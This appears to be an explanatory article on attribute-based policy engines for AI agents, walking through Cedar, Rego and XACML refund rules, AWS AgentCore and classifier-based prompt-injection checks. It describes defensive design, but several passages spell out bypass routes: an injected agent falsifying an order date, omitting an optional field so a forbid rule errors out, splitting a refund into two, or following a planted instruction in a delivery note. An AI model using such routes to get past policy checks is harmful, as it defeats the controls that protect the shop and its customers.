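# Attribute-based policy engines for AI systems: rules for prompts and tool calls, and how to change them safely

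## What is attribute-based access control, and where does it sit in an AI system?

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides who may do what in a computer system by testing written rules against facts about the request, rather than by looking for a name on a list. These facts, called attributes, cover who is making the request, what they want to do, what they want to do it to, and in what circumstances. The component that runs the test is called the policy engine. The first standard language for such rules dates from 2003. Companies now apply ABAC to software built on language models, where the request may be a user's prompt, a model's reply, or a model's attempt to run another program.

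An online shop might use an agent for customer service. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop with a set of tools, which are outside functions such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". The model requests a refund by producing a tool call, a structured request that names the function and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software then runs the function, because the model can't move money itself. In a sample from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the call names a refund tool and gives it an order number (12345), an amount (450) and a reason ("Defective product").

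To run that function, the shop's software needs a payments credential that lets it refund any order the shop has ever taken, because nobody knows in advance which customer will write in. But suppose the shop wants the agent to refund only orders placed by the customer it is serving, up to $500, within thirty days of delivery. The agent has no reason to make the other refunds the credential allows, and access control is how the shop prevents them.

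### Attributes and rules

The usual definition of attribute-based access control comes from *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under this definition, a system grants or refuses a request based on the subject's attributes, the object's attributes, environment conditions, and policies stated in those terms. The subject is the person or software making the request. The object, which many products call the resource, is what the system protects. Environment conditions, such as the time of day or the current threat level, belong to neither the subject nor the object. An attribute is a name with a value, as in "the order's customer is C-881" or "the order's delivery date is 3 September".

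Sources differ slightly on whether actions have attributes. Hu and colleagues hold that they don't, since an operation such as "read" or "delete" is just one value from a fixed set. XACML, the standard language from 2003, does attach attributes to actions, which is more convenient for tool calls. Refunds of $20 and $2,000 on the same order are the same operation, and the amount describes neither the customer nor the order. So it makes sense to count four kinds of attribute for an agent: subject, action, object and environment.

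A rule is then a Boolean function of these attributes, meaning a formula that comes out either true or false. The shop's refund rule, in no particular language, looks like this:

```
permit if
      action.name = "refund"
  and action.amount <= 500
  and order.customer = requester.customer
  and today - order.delivered <= 30 days
```

The third condition compares two attributes with each other rather than with a fixed value, so one line covers every customer the shop has or will have. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) represents a rule as a tuple ⟨SC, OC, EC, OP⟩, which contains conditions on the subject (SC), the object (OC) and the environment (EC), plus the operations the rule covers (OP). The engine grants a request if it satisfies at least one rule. Otherwise, it refuses the request, a principle called default deny.

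### The same rule as a list and as a set of roles

An access-control list, one of the two older methods, records which identities may act on each order. Order 12345 would have an entry reading "agent session for customer C-881: may refund". A person or script has to add an entry at every sale and delete it thirty days after delivery. Hu and colleagues point out that such a list sets permissions before any request is made and keeps them until somebody revisits them, so users accumulate privileges over time. The list also cannot express the $500 limit unless the shop splits "refund" into several operations by size.

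Role-based access control replaces the thousands of entries with one that gives the role "support agent" the privilege "refund orders". But this privilege is as broad as the credential that caused the problem. The shop can narrow it by creating more roles, but with three refund limits, four sales regions and two product lines, it needs 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 roles. The literature calls this growth "role explosion". Even 24 roles can't limit refunds to "the customer's own order", which would take a role for each customer.

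Hu and colleagues observe that access control lists and roles are both special cases of ABAC. A list tests only the attribute "identity", and a role system tests only the attribute "role". An organization that already has roles can therefore keep them and write rules that test role alongside other attributes. Hu and colleagues concede that lists and roles can achieve the same ends as ABAC, but consider them hard to maintain. With many entries, it is hard to show that they match the stated requirement, or to find every place that needs an edit when the requirement changes.

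With ABAC, a shop can lower its limit from $500 to $200 by changing one number, but a typo in that number affects every customer at once.

More and Sural describe defining and managing these rules as complex, costly and error-prone. The attributes also have to be right. If the warehouse records deliveries late, the thirty-day condition will pass orders that it should refuse. Hu and colleagues count it as a benefit that decisions can change when attribute values change, without any edit to the rules. For an agent with a refund tool, this is also a risk, because anyone who can write to the order database can change what the agent may do.

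### The path of one request

A customer writes that her espresso machine arrived broken, and the model produces a call to refund $450 on order 12345. Handling that call involves four components, whose standard names come from Hu and colleagues.

1. The policy enforcement point intercepts the call and holds it. For an agent this is usually a gateway between the agent and its tools.
2. The gateway passes the details of the call to the policy decision point, which is the formal name of the policy engine.
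3. The engine needs facts that the call doesn't contain, such as who placed the order and when it arrived. It gets them from a policy information point, here the order database.
4. The engine evaluates the rules and returns permit or deny. The gateway forwards the call to the refund tool, or sends a refusal back to the agent.

The fourth component, the policy administration point, is where people write, test, debug and store the rules. It is not involved in handling individual requests.

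Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol through which agents discover and call tools. In the arrangement that AWS documents, the gateway acts as the MCP server that the agent connects to, with the real functions registered behind it. AWS sells a policy engine that attaches to this gateway. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* stresses that the engine evaluates calls outside the agent's own code. The shop can therefore change a rule without rebuilding the agent, and nothing the model writes can alter the rule. However, the engine only checks traffic that goes through the gateway. If the agent also has a direct connection to the payments system, calls on that connection bypass the rules.

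Real products don't always offer every attribute the textbook diagram assumes. Under the AWS *Schema constraints* for rules in the Cedar language, each MCP tool becomes an action, the resource is the gateway itself, and a rule can use only facts from the caller's identity and the arguments of the call. The order appears only as a number in those arguments, so a rule can test whether the amount is under the limit, but it can't look up who placed order 12345. The shop could add the customer's number to the arguments, but then the model would be filling in the fact that is supposed to constrain it. With this design, the refund tool has to check who owns the order.

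The subject needs to be chosen with the same care. Hu and colleagues note that software acts on behalf of a person or organisation, but when the software is an agent, the engine may not be able to tell which one. If the caller signs in to the AWS gateway with an OAuth token, a signed statement of identity common on the web, the rules can test the claims in it, such as a username or role. If the caller uses AWS's own machine identities, AWS gives the rules only an identifier for the caller. An agent that signs in once, as itself, then looks the same to the engine whichever customer it is serving, so the engine cannot check a condition like `order.customer = requester.customer`.

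### Four places to intercept

A tool call is only one of the things that pass in and out of a language model. Microsoft lists four "intervention points" for agents on its Foundry platform, and *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* lists the same four for Pydantic's software library.

| Point | What passes through | A check for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in | The customer's message | Is this an attempt to steer the agent off its job? |
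| Tool call out | A function name and arguments | Is the amount within the limit? |
| Tool result in | The order record | Does the record contain text posing as an instruction? |
| Answer out | The reply to the customer | Does the reply reveal another customer's address? |

Attribute rules are easiest to apply to tool calls, because a tool call arrives in named fields with types. For example, a rule can compare the amount, which is a number, with 500. A customer's message has no field that records an attempt to steer the agent, so this has to be inferred from the text, usually with a classifier, which is a model trained to label or score content. Microsoft uses classifiers at all four points, though the checks at the two tool points are still in preview. Pydantic lets the developer choose the method by supplying a function that can allow, block or redact the content, ask for another attempt,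 or hold a tool call for approval. All such checks outside the model, whether rules or classifiers, are called guardrails.

The tool call is also the last point before an agent's action takes effect. If a guardrail blocks the agent's final answer, the customer doesn't see the message but still gets the refund issued two steps earlier.

It is easy to leave one of the points uncovered by accident. On Foundry, an agent's guardrail entirely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail checks prompts and answers for violent content. The agent's guardrail does the same at a different setting but has no such control for tools. The platform therefore scans the user's message and the final reply at the agent's setting, but does not scan tool calls or tool results.

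### Prompt injection, and why the system prompt is not an access control

The shop could instead write "only refund the customer's own orders, and never more than $500" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. A policy engine may seem excessive when one sentence can state the same rule.

The agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. A customer can type such text directly. An attacker can also plant it in material that the agent will process later, such as a delivery note or a product review, which is called indirect prompt injection. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data within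 a prompt. He contrasts this with SQL injection, in which a web form's input runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by marking a value as data, which the database will then never execute. A language model only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text, and the shop's instructions and the attacker's reach it in the same form.

Filtering for suspicious phrases won't make the system prompt a reliable control either, since an attacker can keep rewording the same request. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. A refund agent with a master credential fits that description. He advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, and to constrain the system's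 actions with safeguards that don't depend on a language model.

OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, agrees. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, it says that authorization checks must not be left to the model, through the system prompt or in any other way, because they have to be deterministic and auditable. One of its examples is a banking chatbot whose system prompt contains a $5,000 daily transaction limit. An attacker who learns of the limit can try to bypass it. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of LLM risks. Prompt injection is still first, as SC Media reported in *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and "excessive agency", the risk of giving a model more power to act than it needs, is third.

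A model may not always follow an instruction in its system prompt, even if experiments show that it usually does. The policy engine returns the same decision every time it receives the same attributes, and it can log which rule produced that decision. The refund instruction is still worth including in the system prompt because it makes the agent less likely to attempt refunds that the engine will refuse, and customers would rather read an explanation than an error.

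An attribute rule limits what a successful prompt injection can achieve, but doesn't prevent the injection. David C quotes a principle from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The ownership condition in the refund rule comes close to this, since a customer who takes over the agent can refund only her own recent orders. But she can still get $450 back for a working machine by telling the agent it is defective. The call's "reason" field will then read "Defective product", and a rule that tests this field can't detect that her claim is false. Testing the amount is safer, even though the model fills that in too, because the refund tool pays out exactly the amount the engine checked.

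### The languages

Policy engines need rules that a machine can evaluate, and the languages for writing them go back to XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, which the standards body OASIS ratified in 2003. XACML established much of the vocabulary above and the idea that a policy should state what happens when two of its rules conflict. Its policies are written in XML, which makes them long and hard to read. ALFA, which Pablo Giambiagi designed at the company Axiomatics and released in 2012, expresses the same structures in a compact notation that translates directly into XACML. Later languages share ideas with XACML more than they derive from it. Rego, the language of the general-purpose engine Open Policy Agent, derives from the database query language Datalog and works on JSON, the data format that most web services exchange. Some XACML policies can't be translated into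 Rego. OASIS is still developing XACML and published a draft of version 4.0, with a JSON counterpart, in February 2026.

The AgentCore rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. Cedar has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid, and a forbid overrides a permit when they conflict. AWS's engine also accepts Dogwood, another open-source language, whose rules can refer to earlier events in the same session.

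The sample policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is for a refund tool. It permits a refund if the username in the caller's token is "John" and `context.input.amount < 500`, so it combines an access-control list with an attribute rule, which Cedar allows. The stated requirement is to limit refunds to $500 or less, but a refund of exactly $500 fails the policy's condition.

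## How does a declarative rule decide whether a tool call may run?

A declarative rule lists the conditions under which a call may run, and the policy engine checks whether they hold. Cedar is a good language to examine in detail because its designers have published the exact decision procedure and AWS uses Cedar to check agents' tool calls in Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced the preview of this policy feature in December, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its general release on 3 March.

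### The refund rules in Cedar

A Cedar request has four parts: principal, action, resource and context. "Principal" is Cedar's name for the subject, and the context is a record of everything else about the request, such as the time or a tool call's arguments.

If the shop's application ran Cedar directly, it could make the order the resource and require `resource.customer == principal`. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the language, gives almost the same rule for to-do lists and their owners. In AgentCore the resource is always the gateway, so rules have to get everything about a particular refund from the call's arguments, which they read as `context.input`.

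AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* therefore has a simpler pair of rules for a refund tool. One permits refunds under $500 and the other forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Adding a test for a support role gives:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
when {
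  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.refundAmount < 500
};

// Old orders: no refund, whoever asks
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.system.now > context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
};
```

The lines in round brackets are the scope, which sets which principals, actions and resources the rule covers. The `when` clause adds conditions on attributes. AgentCore turns the claims in the caller's OAuth token into tags, so the permit rule checks that the caller has a role before reading it. The forbid rule adds 90 days to the order date and applies if the result is in the past.

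A rule can also have an `unless` clause for exceptions. In AWS's example, a rule allows a bulk discount for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited editions. A request satisfies a rule if it fits the scope, every `when` condition is true and every `unless` condition is false. In a `forbid` rule, `unless` exempts some calls from the block, but AWS notes that an exempted call still needs a `permit` rule.

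Cedar's documentation gives the decision procedure in three steps:

1. If the request satisfies any forbid, deny it.
2. Otherwise, if it satisfies any permit, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

Here are four calls to the refund tool:

| Caller, amount, age of order | Permit satisfied? | Forbid satisfied? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, $320, 12 days | Yes | No | Allow |
| Support, $320, 120 days | Yes | Yes | Deny, because the forbid overrides the permit |
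| Support, $740, 12 days | No | No | Deny by default |
| No role, $50, 5 days | No | No | Deny by default |

Cedar returns the rules that determined each decision. For the 120-day-old order, it returns the forbid rule. For the last two calls, it returns an empty list, so a developer can't tell from it whether the amount or the role caused the denial.

The role comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, but the model writes both the amount and the order date. Unlike a false amount, a false date doesn't change what the tool pays out. A model under an attacker's influence can put last Tuesday's date on a 120-day-old order, and the engine will allow the refund. AWS promises that the forbid rule will stop any refund more than 90 days after the order date, but this holds only if the model reports the date correctly. The refund tool should check the date against the order database, or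 the shop's own code should supply it.

Other products let rules test more facts that the model doesn't control. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* documents a Cedar check for an agent-building library. Developers can write a function that adds fields to the context, separate from the model's arguments. MuleSoft's *MCP Attribute-Based Access Control* lets Cedar rules test the caller's IP address, request headers and service tier as well as token claims.

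### Why the order of the rules cannot matter

Many firewalls read their rules from the top and stop at the first match. Under that scheme, the $320 refund on the 120-day-old order would go through if the permit came first. Cedar's algorithm, as Cutler and colleagues define it, instead collects the set *S* of all rules that the request satisfies. It then allows the request if and only if

*S* contains at least one permit, and *S* contains no forbid.

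A set has no order, so moving a rule up or down the file changes nothing. This also depends on Cedar rules having no side effects, which means that evaluating one can't change the data another reads.

Adding a forbid rule can therefore never allow a call that was previously blocked, and adding a permit rule can never block one that was previously allowed. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses this property for an emergency stop, `forbid(principal, action, resource);`, which blocks every tool on the gateway regardless of the other rules.

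Cutler and colleagues modeled Cedar in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and proved that the model denies requests by default and that forbid rules override permit rules. They also run the production engine and the Lean model on the same random inputs and compare the results. The proofs exposed several bugs, and the random tests exposed nearly two dozen. For a team that uses Cedar, mistakes in its own rules are probably a greater risk than mistakes in the engine.

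### Generating a schema from the tools

A rule that misspells `refundAmount` as `refundAmuont` will never work. Cedar can catch the typo before it affects a customer if it has a schema, which describes the actions that exist and the data that comes with each. Most of this information already exists for an agent's tools, since every MCP tool describes its arguments in JSON Schema, a machine-readable format.

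AgentCore generates the Cedar schema from these descriptions and turns each tool's arguments into a record with typed fields. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the service checks every new or edited rule against the schema, and developers can't switch this check off. In AWS's example, a rule that names `nonExistentTool` fails with an error and never takes effect. Strands Agents also generates a schema, and rejects a rule that misspells `delete_record` as `deleet_record`. But according to Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, it validates rules against a schema only if the developer passes in the list of tools.

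The generated types affect how the shop must write its rules. AWS maps a JSON integer to Cedar's `Long` type and any other JSON number to `Decimal`. If the refund tool accepts amounts like 319.99, `refundAmount` is a `Decimal`. Cedar compares decimals with a method, as in `context.input.refundAmount.lessThan(decimal("500.00"))`, so a plain `< 500` fails validation. If the tool takes whole cents, `< 500` passes validation but limits refunds to less than $5.

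AWS's documentation is also unclear about dates. Its 90-day rule treats the order date as a date value, but its published type mappings have no entry for dates and turn a JSON string into a Cedar string. The same documentation lists `context.input` as the only available context, although AWS elsewhere describes `context.system.now` as the way to write time-based conditions. A developer who copies the 90-day rule should check it against the schema their gateway generates.

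### Hiding tools that the engine would always deny

An agent usually starts by asking the gateway which tools it can use. At that point the engine has the caller's identity, but not the details of any refund they might request. AgentCore therefore uses partial evaluation, which fills in the known values and simplifies each rule as far as possible. Cedar's programming library sorts the results into satisfied rules, false rules and residual rules, whose outcome still depends on unknown values.

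For a caller with the support role, the permit simplifies to `context.input.refundAmount < 500`. Some refunds could satisfy that, so the tool stays on the list. For a caller with no role, the permit is false whatever the amount, and no other rule could allow a refund, so the gateway leaves the refund tool off the list. The model in the fourth row of the table would therefore probably never attempt its $50 refund.

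The engine protects against forbidden calls by checking every call, whether or not the tool was on the list shown to the model. Leaving a tool off the list mainly saves the agent from attempting calls that are bound to fail. AWS argues that hiding tools this way eliminates a whole class of risk, because a model can't call a tool that it doesn't know exists. That seems too strong, since a model can guess a tool's name, and an attacker can put the name in a prompt.

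### When a fact is missing

Suppose the refund tool makes the order date optional because it can look up the date. The model calls the tool to refund $320 on the 120-day-old order and leaves the date out. When Cedar evaluates the forbid, it tries to read `context.input.orderDate`, which doesn't exist, so it raises an error. Cutler and colleagues considered returning an empty value instead, as many programming languages would, but decided against it.

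The engine then ignores the rule that raised the error, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) confirms. Only the permit still applies, so the shop pays a refund that the forbid was written to prevent. An attacker who can steer the model could cause this deliberately by having it omit the optional argument, which is easier than inventing a plausible date.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post on traps in the language, describes a similar case. A company permits all connections but forbids those to an administration endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork` is true. Its software omits this field for outside connections instead of setting it to false. The forbid rule therefore raises an error on exactly the connections it should block, so Cedar allows them.

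An error in a permit has the opposite effect. If the engine skips the only permit that could have applied, it denies the request by default. This is safer, but it can still block people who should have access. In another example from One Cloud Please, a permit lets staff log in from the main site, or from anywhere if they have an emergency account, but the rule misspells the emergency attribute. Cedar stops evaluating an "or" once the first half is true, so logins from the main site never reach the typo. The error occurs only when someone logs in from elsewhere, so staff with emergency accounts are locked out when they need them.

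Cedar's designers knew about the danger with forbid rules. According to its documentation, they considered denying any request on which a rule raises an error, but rejected the idea because adding one faulty rule to 100 working ones could make an application refuse every request. They also note that the engine reports errors alongside its decision, so an application can turn an allow into a deny.

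This is a reasonable default for a general-purpose language, but for an agent that can move money, a burst of refused refunds probably does less harm than a burst of wrong ones. Strands Agents denies the tool call on any evaluation error. Cerbos, a separate policy engine, added a strict mode on 6 October 2026 that denies when a condition causes an error, instead of silently skipping the error. The evaluation steps that AWS publishes for AgentCore cover only rules that match, so a team that relies on a forbid rule there should send a test call with the field missing to see whether it is denied.

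The schema helps as well. According to Cedar's security guide, the validator detects a rule that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. But it is easy to add this check in a way that makes things worse:

```
when {
  context.input has orderDate &&
  context.system.now > context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
}
```

If the date is missing, the first line is false, so the forbid doesn't apply and the refund goes through. This version would pass the check for missing attributes, and there is no longer even an error to notice. The forbid has to block refunds unless the call proves that the order is recent:

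```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input has orderDate &&
  context.system.now <= context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
};
```

Alternatively, the shop can put the date test in the permit, where a missing date leads to a denial. Strands Agents gives similar advice about restricting a tool by environment. A rule that permits only "staging" and "dev" will deny any other value, but a rule that forbids only "production" will let "prod" and "Production" through.

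### The same rules in Rego and XACML

Rego has no permit or forbid. The author has to define both:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    permitted
    not forbidden
}

permitted if {
    input.tool == "ProcessRefund"
    input.claims.role == "support"
    input.args.refundAmount < 500
}

forbidden if {
    input.tool == "ProcessRefund"
    ordered := time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.args.orderDate)
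    time.now_ns() - ordered > 90 * 24 * 60 * 60 * 1000000000
}
```

A rule holds only if every line inside its braces holds. The program gives the same four decisions as the Cedar version, but here the author has to write the lines that deny by default and give forbids priority. If the author forgets `not forbidden`, the program still runs, but the 90-day limit has no effect. Cutler and colleagues object that every Rego author has to invent a way to express "allow" and "deny", which later readers then have to work out.

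Rego also allows the refund when `orderDate` is missing, because `forbidden` then has no value and `not forbidden` counts as true. As in Cedar, the policy author can prevent this by allowing a refund only when `orderDate` shows that the order is recent.

In return, Rego can express more. It can add up the prices of the items in an order and compare the total with $500, whereas Cedar can't sum a list. A Rego rule can also send an HTTP request to the order database to find out who placed order 12345. The shop could then write the ownership condition that AgentCore can't check, but its refunds would depend on the database responding in time.

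Cedar gives up this power so that its rules are predictable. It has no general loops, so every evaluation finishes, typically in time proportional to the size of the rules. Cutler and colleagues say Rego can take exponential time in the worst case, though they expect typical authorization rules to run much faster. They measured both on a model of Google Drive's permissions with 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders. The median decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar and 676 in Rego. Most of the authors worked at AWS, and the test favors Cedar, which has built-in support for nested groups and folders, while Rego has to compute the nesting. The refund rules have no nesting. Either delay would also be negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond.

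Cedar's restrictions matter more for analysis, because they let software translate any rule set that passes validation into logical formulas and determine whether two versions would ever decide a request differently. No general method can do this for Datalog, from which Rego derives. For a shop that edits its refund limits often, this is probably the best argument for Cedar.

XACML instead lets each policy name a combining algorithm to resolve conflicts between rules. For the $320 refund on the 120-day-old order, where one rule permits and another denies, "deny-overrides" refuses the refund and "permit-overrides" allows it. "First-applicable" follows whichever of the two rules is listed first, so order matters again. This is flexible, but a reader can't tell what a rule does without knowing which algorithm governs it.

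XACML also handles errors differently. Besides permit and deny, it can return "not applicable" if no rule matches and "indeterminate" if an error occurs. Under deny-overrides, if the deny rule raises an error and another rule permits the request, the result is indeterminate, and the enforcement point has to decide what to do. If it fails closed, it refuses the request when the order date is missing.

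### Outcomes other than yes and no

The $740 refund might be legitimate, so the shop may want a person to look at it before the agent turns the customer away. Cedar can only allow or deny. Arcjet sells a policy product based on Rego that offers more options. According to Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents*, the application that receives a decision can stop the operation, request human approval, or return an explanation to the agent. AWS cautions against making approval the main control, since people who have to approve everything get tired and stop reading.

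A shop can treat approval as another attribute in Cedar. When a manager approves a refund, the shop's code records the approval in the context, and a second permit allows approved refunds of up to $2,000. The code must tie each approval to one order and one amount, or the model could get approval for $740 and then submit $1,900.

This second permit allows the $740 refund. The forbid still blocks the refund on the 120-day-old order, whoever approves it, because it overrides both permits. Limits that a manager may waive therefore belong in permits, and forbids should cover only limits that nobody may waive.

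The enforcement point can also defer a call, for example while the order database is down. The engine should evaluate the call again before releasing it, because an order that was 89 days old on Friday will be over the limit on Monday.

Another option is to narrow the request, by cutting $740 to $499 and letting it through. In AgentCore, an interceptor could do this. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes interceptors as custom functions that run before or after each tool call. But unless the agent is informed of the change, it will tell the customer that $740 is on the way.

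Refusing a call and explaining why is often simpler. Strands Agents sends the reason for a denial back to the agent, which can then ask for a smaller refund or pass the customer to a person. But the agent can also issue two refunds of $370, since the permit rule allows each of them. A standard Cedar rule has access only to the current request, so preventing this requires a rule that can refer to earlier calls.

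## How can rules govern prompts and other free text?

The refund rules so far test an amount, a date and a role, each with its own typed field. A customer's message has no such fields, and an attacker can evade a search for suspicious phrases by rewording them.

Most systems run a classifier on the message before applying the rule. The classifier returns a number between 0 and 1 for some property, such as how closely the text resembles a prompt injection. The policy engine compares this number with a threshold, as it would any other numeric attribute, so it never has to interpret language.

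### Classifier scores in Cedar rules

AgentCore's rules have been able to use such scores since 17 June, when AWS announced the feature in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The scores come from Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content-checking service, which offers three checks. The default thresholds below come from *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026), which reports a hands-on test.

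| Check | What it looks for | Score | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Severity | 0.2 |
| Prompt attack | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, prompt leakage | Severity | 0.4 |
| Sensitive information | 31 kinds of data, such as email addresses | Confidence | 0.2 |

A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions, and prompt leakage is an attempt to make it reveal its system prompt. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes separate checks for jailbreaks, prompt leakage and prompt injection, so an organization can test for injection alone. According to AWS's *Concepts*, the checks return scores but don't block or rewrite anything. The Cedar rule determines whether to block.

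Adapted from Jinno's example, a rule for the refund agent would look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundAgent___POST:/invocations",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::PromptAttack(
    ["PROMPT_INJECTION"], [context.input.prompt]
  )["PROMPT_INJECTION"]
    .confidenceScore
    .greaterThan(decimal("0.4"))
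};
```

The action here is a request to the agent, not a call to one of its tools. The classifier receives only the field named in the rule, in this case `prompt`. If the shop's software puts the conversation in a field called `messages`, the rule has to name that field instead. The same kind of rule can check text being sent to a tool or a model behind the gateway.

AWS's *Score definitions* explains that a severity score measures how strongly the content matches a category, not how sure the classifier is. A score of 0.4 for prompt injection therefore doesn't mean a 40% chance of an attack. Only the sensitive-information check returns a measure of certainty, but the Cedar rule uses the field name `confidenceScore` for both kinds of score, which makes severity scores easy to misread.

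In AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, a text scores 0.8 for violence and 0.2 for hate. With both thresholds at the default of 0.2, a rule like the one above would block the text for violence but not for hate, because a score must exceed the threshold to trigger a block. AWS's command-line tool writes the default into the rule if the developer gives no threshold, but these values are only starting points. AWS also lets a team log a guardrail rule's decisions without enforcing them, which helps the team choose a threshold based on live traffic.

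AgentCore also has a third kind of rule, `suppressOutput`, which checks an action's result after the action has run and withholds any result that breaks the rule. The shop could use one to keep an order record from the model if the delivery note contains a planted instruction, but not to stop a refund, which would already have gone through. Jinno also found that these rules blocked every response from an agent that streamed its answers piece by piece, because the check requires one complete JSON response.

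In another test, Jinno wrote one guardrail rule to cover two model providers. The service accepted the rule but then refused every request to one of the providers, even harmless ones, with the message that it could not evaluate a guardrail policy because an attribute was missing. Cedar on its own ignores a forbid rule that raises an error, so AgentCore seems to treat guardrail rules more strictly. This protects the shop's money, but a team that tested only the working provider would have locked out everyone on the other. Jinno fixed the problem by writing a separate rule for each provider.

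### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose the shop's agent receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 0.1% are malicious. At its threshold, the classifier catches 95% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones.

| | Prompts | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 4,995 | 994,005 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,945 | 994,055 |

Of the 5,945 blocks, 950 (about 16%) are correct, and the rest stop honest customers' prompts. The classifier is reasonably accurate, but honest prompts outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more blocks than the attacks do.

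In general, if *p* is the malicious share of prompts, *c* the share of those that the rule catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of blocks that are right is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half of its blocks to be correct at the same catch rate, the shop would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.095%, less than a fifth of the current one. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but makes the rule miss more attacks. The shop could instead apply the check where attacks are more common. If 1% of the prompts there are malicious, about 66% of the same classifier's blocks are correct.

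The shop's response to a flagged prompt also matters. If it passes flagged conversations to its staff, they have to read 5,945 for every million prompts, and 4,995 honest customers wait for an answer instead of getting a refusal.

The 50 missed attacks are also more serious than they seem, because an attacker can reword a prompt and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. The limits on the refund tool must therefore hold even when the classifier misses an attack.

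### How far to trust each attribute

The policy engine is deterministic, but its decisions on the same text can vary because a classifier may not return the same score each time. Jinno sent the same violent threat in Japanese four times to a model behind the gateway, and the rule blocked it three times. Jinno attributes this to the score moving above and below 0.2, the threshold above which the rule blocks a message.

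Attributes therefore differ in how much a rule can rest on them. From most to least trustworthy, the refund agent has these:

| Attribute | Example | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity claim | The caller's role | Somebody steals the token, or assigned the wrong role |
| Application record | The delivery date in the order database | The warehouse enters it late, or somebody alters it |
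| Argument written by the model | The order date in a tool call | The model makes a mistake or follows an attacker |
| Classifier score | 0.35 for prompt injection | An attacker rewords the text, or the score shifts between runs |
| Judgement by another model | "This refund matches the request" | The second model misunderstands, or follows planted text |

The order of the rows is a rule of thumb. For example, a rule can rely fully on the refund amount even though the model writes it. A delivery note comes from the order database, but it is only as trustworthy as whoever typed it. The last two rows can also swap, since a strong language model may judge a difficult message better than a small classifier does.

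Under Cedar's decision procedure, weaker attributes such as classifier scores are safer in forbid rules than in permit rules. If a score appears only in a forbid, an attacker who fools the classifier gets no more than the permits already allow. In a permit, the same error could grant a refund that no other rule supports. A shop can therefore base its permits on signed claims, records and amounts, and use scores and judgements in its forbids.

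### Letting a model fill in the attributes

A prompt-injection score describes a piece of text, but the shop would rather know whether a refund is what the customer asked for. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer such questions by choosing from a fixed list of values, which ordinary rules then test. They call these values meta-attributes because they describe how the request, the tool and the arguments relate.

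Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 12345, and the delivery note on that order contains planted text telling the agent to refund order 67890 too. The agent proposes both refunds. The model that fills in the attributes should describe them like this:

| Question | Possible values | Order 12345 | Order 67890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | True, false | True | True |
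| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | Clear | Clear |
| Is the action risky? | High, low | High | High |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | Direct | Direct |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | Aligned, misaligned | Aligned | Misaligned |

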